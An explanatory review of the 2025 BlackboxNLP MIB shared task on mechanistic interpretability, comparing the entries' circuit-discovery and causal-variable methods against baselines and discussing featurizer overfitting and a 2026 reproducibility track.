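At the Technion, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores and changed how they selected edges. They had noticed that some edges seemed helpful in one sample of the data and harmful in another. Over ten samples this happened to 9.1 per cent of edges for GPT-2 on indirect objects and 6.5 per cent for Qwen on multiple choice. They tried three remedies:

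- Bootstrapping recomputes the scores on random resamples of the training data and drops edges whose sign is uncertain.
- A positive-negative ratio reserves part of the circuit for helpful edges. With a ratio of 0.6 and room for 100 edges, the 60 most helpful go in first, and the other 40 are the strongest of the rest, whatever their sign.
- Integer linear programming chooses all the edges together. It maximizes their total score while keeping the circuit within its size limit and every component in it connected. The usual greedy method works back from the output and adds the best available edge each time.

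The integer program was much better than the greedy method at maximizing total score, but the resulting circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the edge scores don't capture the edges' importance well enough. On the public test sets, their chosen combinations beat the greedy baseline in four of six settings on each metric. The largest improvement in CMD was 0.0026, and in one of the other settings CMD got worse by about 0.01.

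The third team, from the Politecnico di Milano, scored whole paths from the input to the output. Patching a single edge affects every later component, so the edge's score includes the effects of many paths. In *IPE*, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) instead calculate how a change in one component alters the input to the next component on the path, pass on only that alteration, and continue to the output. A model has too many paths to test them all, so the search starts at the output, works backwards, and extends only partial paths whose effect exceeds a threshold.

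Brunello and colleagues compared their result with the 26-head circuit for identifying indirect objects that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand in GPT-2 Small. They recovered 97.5 per cent of its components but only 47.6 per cent of its edges. Their method scores paths, but MIB accepts scores only for edges or components. They therefore gave each edge the sum of the scores of all the paths through it, which discarded some of the detail that distinguishes the method.

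### Results

The table shows private-test scores for the three required combinations, with CPR first and CMD second.

| Method | GPT-2, indirect objects | Qwen, indirect objects | Qwen, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
| Edge activation patching | 2.39 / 0.01 | 1.20 / 0.48 | 0.87 / 0.35 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.89 / 0.03 | 1.73 / 0.02 | 1.15 / 0.08 |
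| EAP-IG-activations | 1.84 / 0.02 | 1.61 / 0.01 | 0.76 / 0.05 |
| Hybrid ensemble (Mondorf and colleagues) | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| Edge selection (Nikankin and colleagues) | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |
| Path scoring (Brunello and colleagues) | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

The baselines here differ slightly from those in the results paper. Arad and colleagues compare the hybrid's CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2 with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs and 2.30 for edge activation patching. Those two baseline figures match MIB's public-test scores, although the caption describes the whole table as private. Against the private baselines, the hybrid's lead over edge activation patching shrinks from 0.13 to 0.04, and the edge-selection method's small lead over EAP-IG-inputs disappears. The EAP-IG-inputs baseline for Qwen on multiple choice is uncertain. Mondorf and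 colleagues give a CPR of 1.15, but MIB's private-test table has 1.61. The public score was 1.16, so 1.15 is more plausible. If 1.61 is right, the hybrid did worse than the baseline there.

The hybrid ensemble still looks strongest on CPR. It leads on GPT-2, ties with the parallel ensemble on the indirect-object task with Qwen, and needs far less compute than exact patching would on a larger model. On CMD, the indirect-object task left little room for improvement because the baselines were already within 0.03 of a perfect score. The hybrid's 0.04 on multiple choice is the lowest in its column, but only 0.01 below EAP-IG-activations.

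There was more room for improvement on Llama-3.1, the largest model, but only the edge-selection team tried it. On indirect objects, they raised CPR from 2.04 to 2.39. On multiple choice, their CMD of 0.45 was worse than that of plain EAP, which Arad and colleagues list at 0.09 and which scored 0.12 on the private test. Bootstrapping may be the cause, since it had also raised Qwen's CMD on multiple choice from 0.14 to 0.33 in the team's validation tests. But Nikankin and colleagues reported only on the three smaller models, so this remains a guess. No team entered the two Llama science settings, where the best baselines had CMDs of 0.10 and 0.19.

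Path scoring did well on GPT-2, but on indirect object identification in Qwen its CPR was 0.35, barely above the 0.28 of random circuits. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few edges in a model with many more layers, and that a lower threshold would help. On GPT-2, CPR fell from 2.24 to 0.72 when they removed each path instead of replacing it with its counterfactual version. Mueller and colleagues similarly found that baselines that used counterfactual activations to find circuits did better than those that used averages. A high score therefore partly reflects how well a method matches MIB's own way of patching.

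These results don't support the statement in the results paper that every submission matched or came close to the strongest baselines. They better support its other conclusion, that there was no clear winner and the best method depended on the metric.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Only four teams entered the shared task, with ten methods in total. Three of them entered the circuit track, with eight methods. The fourth entered only the track on causal variables, and eight of its nine authors were also on Mondorf's team, so in effect three research groups took part. In the circuit track, Mondorf's and Brunello's teams covered just the three required combinations, while Nikankin's covered nine of the eleven.

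Arad and colleagues caution that an empty cell in the table does not necessarily mean a method was too slow, because the team may have lacked memory or processor time before the deadline. They did not measure running time, so the table cannot show whether an ensemble of four methods was worth the extra computation. They also give no margins of error, though differences of 0.01 or 0.02 on 50 multiple-choice questions could easily be due to chance.

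Differences in implementation can change scores by more than a new method improves them. Mondorf and colleagues warn that they could not precisely reproduce MIB's public baselines. On GPT-2's public test set, Nikankin and colleagues' greedy baseline had a CPR of 2.49, while Mueller and colleagues had reported 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. Mueller and colleagues usually took the highest-scoring edges without a greedy search, which may explain the gap. The gap of 0.64 is larger than the hybrid's lead of 0.54 over EAP-IG-inputs on the private set.

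Two of the organizers, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, co-wrote the edge-selection entry with five others. Arad and two of those co-authors, Yaniv Nikankin and Anja Reusch, had also helped to create MIB. The announced judges were the organizers and MIB's creators, so they included people with an entry of their own. Mohebbi was not an author of any of the three circuit entries.

The private test set is a partial safeguard, because the same code scored every team on examples that were not public. It does not prevent bias in judging novelty or describing the results, and it does not remove the advantage of knowing the benchmark well. Entrants could also submit twice a week to a public leaderboard, which allowed more than twenty scored attempts between May and August. There is no sign that anyone exploited this, and the published table includes the Technion team's poor score on Llama.

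A stronger check would use a model whose circuit is known. MIB includes one, a small Transformer trained to solve the indirect-object task with a particular circuit. A method's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit above one from outside it. EAP-IG-activations scored 0.81. Edge activation patching scored 0.28, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, although it had one of the best records on GPT-2. The results paper reports no scores on this model for any of the three entries.

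*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that MIB tests whether a method finds the right components, while people still do most of the work of explaining what those components do. The paper proposes a separate benchmark for AI agents that attempt this explanation.

The organizers left the leaderboard open after the workshop, and researchers have continued to use the benchmark. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) reports that RelP, a newer attribution method, had the best CMD on three of Llama-3.1's five tasks and the second best on the other two. The comparison used the baselines from the original MIB paper, so it does not show whether RelP would beat the 2025 entries.

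## The 2025 shared task: finding causal variables, and whether to trust the result

In the circuit track, entrants looked for the parts of a model that carry out a task. In the second track, they looked for a single causal variable, a quantity that a person can name and that a model may compute while working out an answer, such as the carried 1 in an addition. One team entered this track, with two methods. Both beat the baselines on several variables, but a high score does not guarantee that the model itself uses the variable.

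### Swapping the carried one

To add 17 and 25 on paper, you add 7 and 5, write down the 2, carry the 1 and get 42. In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues wrote this procedure out as a small causal model, with one variable for the carry. They then tested whether anything inside a language model plays the same role. The test needs a second sum in which nothing is carried, such as 30 + 47:

1. The researcher runs the language model on both sums and takes the activation at the same layer and token from each run.
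2. A featurizer, an invertible function, maps both activations into a space where the carry should be easier to isolate.
3. The researcher replaces the features assigned to the carry in 17 + 25 with those from 30 + 47, and leaves the other features alone.
4. The inverse function maps the result back into an ordinary activation, and the model finishes its run on 17 + 25.

In the written procedure, setting the carry to 0 changes the answer from 42 to 32. If the language model also answers 32, the swapped features behaved like a carry. An answer of 42 would mean the swap made no difference, and 77 would mean it had brought over the whole second sum.

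The score is the share of cases in which the model's answer changes, or stays the same, as the causal model predicts:

score = (pairs with the predicted answer) / (all pairs).

Mueller and colleagues left out pairs in which the model gets either sum wrong without any intervention.

What counts as a good score depends on the pairs. In the addition task, half the pairs are random, and the swap should change the answer in about half of these. In the non-random pairs, the swap should always change the answer. With 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, for example, the answer should change from 92 to 82. An intervention with no effect would therefore score about 25 per cent. One that copied the whole second answer would fail on nearly all the random pairs but pass this example, because 11 + 71 is also 82. If the other non-random pairs work the same way, copying would score about 50 per cent without isolating the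 carry.

In the multiple-choice task, the variables are the position of the right option and the letter that the model has to give. Questions about cities, taken from an earlier benchmark called RAVEL, have variables for a city's country, continent and language. They also test whether changing one variable affects the others. If a researcher replaces Paris's continent with Tokyo's, the model should place Paris in Asia but still give its country as France.

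### Directions, neurons and sparse autoencoders

The crudest baseline swaps the entire activation, which usually changes several variables at once. The strongest is distributed alignment search (DAS), Geiger and colleagues' method for finding directions in activation space. In an invented example, an activation has only two numbers, (3, 1) for the first sum and (0, 2) for the second, and the model stores the carry in their total. The totals are 4 and 2, and the differences are 2 and −2. To change only the carry, the researcher needs a total of 2 and a difference of 2, which gives (2, 0). Swapping either number alone would give the wrong total, and swapping both would also change the difference. DAS starts from random directions at right angles to one another and adjusts them until swaps along them produce the predicted answers as often as possible on the training data.

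Another baseline learns a mask, a list of which features to swap and which to leave. Mueller and colleagues applied masks to single neurons (their term for the individual numbers in an activation) and to the features of public sparse autoencoders, including Gemma Scope from the 2024 workshop.

Sparse autoencoder features had lower average scores across layers than neurons in all 16 combinations of model and variable where Mueller and colleagues could compare the two. For the variable representing the country a city is in, autoencoder features scored 50 per cent in Llama-3.1 and neurons scored 53. At the best single layer, autoencoder features were ahead in three of the 16 combinations, each time by one point.

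This is a poor result for autoencoders, whose purpose is to separate a model's concepts, but it applies only to ready-made ones and to variables that researchers had chosen in advance. It also doesn't show that neurons are the best unit, since DAS usually beat them. DAS has an advantage, though, because it uses the causal model to construct its features, while the masks can only select from existing features. Mueller and colleagues took the good scores of masks applied to neurons as a sign that single neurons can still be useful units of analysis.

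### Two variations on DAS

Lea Hirlimann and eight colleagues entered two extensions of DAS. Arad and colleagues call the simpler one orthogonal. It passes the features through tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so that 0.5 becomes about 0.46 and 3 becomes about 0.995. The other, the non-linear featurizer, puts a small multi-layer network before the tanh step:

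*h* = GELU(*W*ᵤ*x*)  and  *x̂* = tanh(*W*_d *h*).

Here *x* is the vector of features, *W*ᵤ and *W*_d are learned matrices, and GELU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. DAS can only find variables that lie along straight directions, but the added network can combine features in ways that no single direction captures.

The table gives scores on Llama-3.1 in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. A dash means the team did not enter.

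| Variable | DAS | Tanh only | Added network |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| City's country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| City's language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Carried one | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |
| Position of the right option | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Letter of the right option | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) |

The gains on cities are large, both at the best layer and on average. There was no gain on the carry. The multiple-choice gains are small, and on Qwen-2.5 the tanh-only entry and DAS both scored 78 per cent at finding the position of the right option. The large gains all come from one set of questions on one model, although Arad and colleagues describe significant gains across tasks and models. The team submitted no entries for Gemma-2, the science questions or indirect object identification.

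Some of the improvement may also have come from more careful training. The DAS scores are those already published by Mueller and colleagues, who had not searched exhaustively for the best settings for any baseline. Without a DAS run with the same amount of tuning, it is hard to tell how much the tanh step contributed.

The carry was difficult for every method. The baselines performed at chance on Gemma-2, and Mueller and colleagues saw only faint signs of success on Llama-3.1. They suggest that the models may not have a carry variable, or may store it in a non-linear form. At the 2024 workshop, Csordás and colleagues had reported that recurrent networks stored other information non-linearly.

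*The Lookahead Limitation*, a paper by Baeumel, Van Genabith and Ostermann in the *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2025), which Mohebbi co-edited, makes the first explanation somewhat more plausible. They found that language models add numbers with a shortcut that looks only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, the first digit of the answer depends on whether 4 + 5 receives a carry from 7 + 5, two digits away. The models failed on exactly this kind of sum. A model with this shortcut does not follow the full school procedure, though it might still keep something like a carry for the neighbouring digit.

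### Could the featurizer supply the variable itself?

The main objection to non-linear featurizers is that they may be too powerful. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that researchers can match any neural network to any algorithm for the task if there is no limit on the featurizer's complexity. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, that each layer has some activation that leads to each possible output, and that the network solves the task.

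For example, 17 + 25 produces an activation that no other input does, so a complicated enough featurizer can treat that activation as a label for the sum and map it to a carry of 1, as a lookup table would. When the researcher changes the 1 to a 0, the featurizer's inverse can return whichever activation makes the model answer 32. The test then gives a perfect score even if the model never computes a carry, because the featurizer has supplied it.

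Sutter and colleagues also showed that training can find such functions in practice. They tested a one-variable algorithm for the indirect-object task, in which the variable records the order of the names. They looked for this variable in Pythia language models of four sizes, from 31 to 410 million parameters. With a non-linear featurizer, the score was 100 per cent on models with random, untrained weights, which cannot do the task.

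They then followed the largest model through its training. The model began to learn the task around step 3,000, but an eight-layer featurizer scored nearly 100 per cent from the start. The scores of a linear featurizer, the kind DAS uses, rose roughly in line with the model's ability. That seems to favour linear methods, but Sutter and colleagues could not formally justify preferring them, and even the linear featurizer sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task.

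The choice of featurizer can also change where researchers conclude a variable is. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether the vectors in two pairs were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The scores for the intermediate comparisons fell sharply in the third layer with a linear featurizer, as if the information had become harder to reach there, but were close to perfect in every layer with a non-linear one.

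Researchers had met much the same problem with probes, which can memorize the labels. Hewitt and Liang proposed a control for this in 2019, and the description-length score in Mohebbi's 2021 workshop paper was another attempt. A trained intervention function can memorize too, although interventions were supposed to avoid the problem. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers debating probes never agreed on how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

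Their results do not show that the 2025 entries went wrong in this way. The featurizers that scored well on untrained models were far more elaborate than a tanh step, and one- and two-layer versions reached perfect scores only later in the model's training. Arad and colleagues write that the team used the added network only during training. If the featurizer they scored was an ordinary rotation, as in DAS, the theorem is much less relevant to it, but their description does not make clear whether it was.

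Arad and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that the simpler entry did about as well as the more expressive one and calling for more controls to ensure that a featurizer isolates concepts the model really has. The similar scores are somewhat reassuring because they suggest that the extra capacity was not responsible for the gains, but both featurizers could still have learned part of the task. The tanh-only version's failure on the carry is mild evidence that it does not find whatever researchers look for. Testing the version with the added network would have been more informative, but the team did not enter it for that variable.

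It would also help to repeat the procedure on a copy of Llama-3.1 with random weights and to test it on unfamiliar material. The circuit track had random circuits for comparison, but the table for this track has no equivalent. When Sutter and colleagues trained a featurizer on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored low, so testing on unfamiliar material can expose memorization. MIB's private test for indirect object identification uses new names, but the team did not enter that task.

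### The 2026 track on reproducibility

For the BlackboxNLP workshop in Budapest on 28 October 2026, the organizers, still including Mohebbi, added a special track on reproducibility and reliability. In the call for papers, they warned that popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for randomly initialized networks, and that some well-known findings may hold only for particular datasets or models. They invited papers of up to six pages that repeat an established result and add to it, and encouraged authors to include random baselines, report effect sizes, and try models and datasets that the original study did not cover. They acknowledged that such incremental work is usually hard to publish.

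The organizers also announced a Reproducibility Challenge, in which participants could re-examine a paper. According to BlackboxNLP, they could strengthen its baselines, remove parts of its method to see which ones matter, try the method in new settings, or evaluate it with other measures, including human judgements of whether it is useful. The first two options would suit the 2025 featurizers well, because participants could compare them with a better-tuned DAS and test a version without the tanh step.

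The organizers welcomed negative results but did not present the challenge as an attack on earlier work. One of their examples is a 2025 paper by three of them (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov), which found that sparse autoencoders steer a model's output well if researchers select the right features. That result is compatible with MIB's, because steering a model is a different task from isolating a known variable.

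Seven of the eight organizers in 2026, including Mohebbi, had co-written the shared-task paper, which called for more controls. The organizers ask for the same kind of controls in the special track. But neither the call for papers nor the challenge page mentions the shared task, and the concerns they cite also cover probing, feature attribution and other methods that the shared task did not test.
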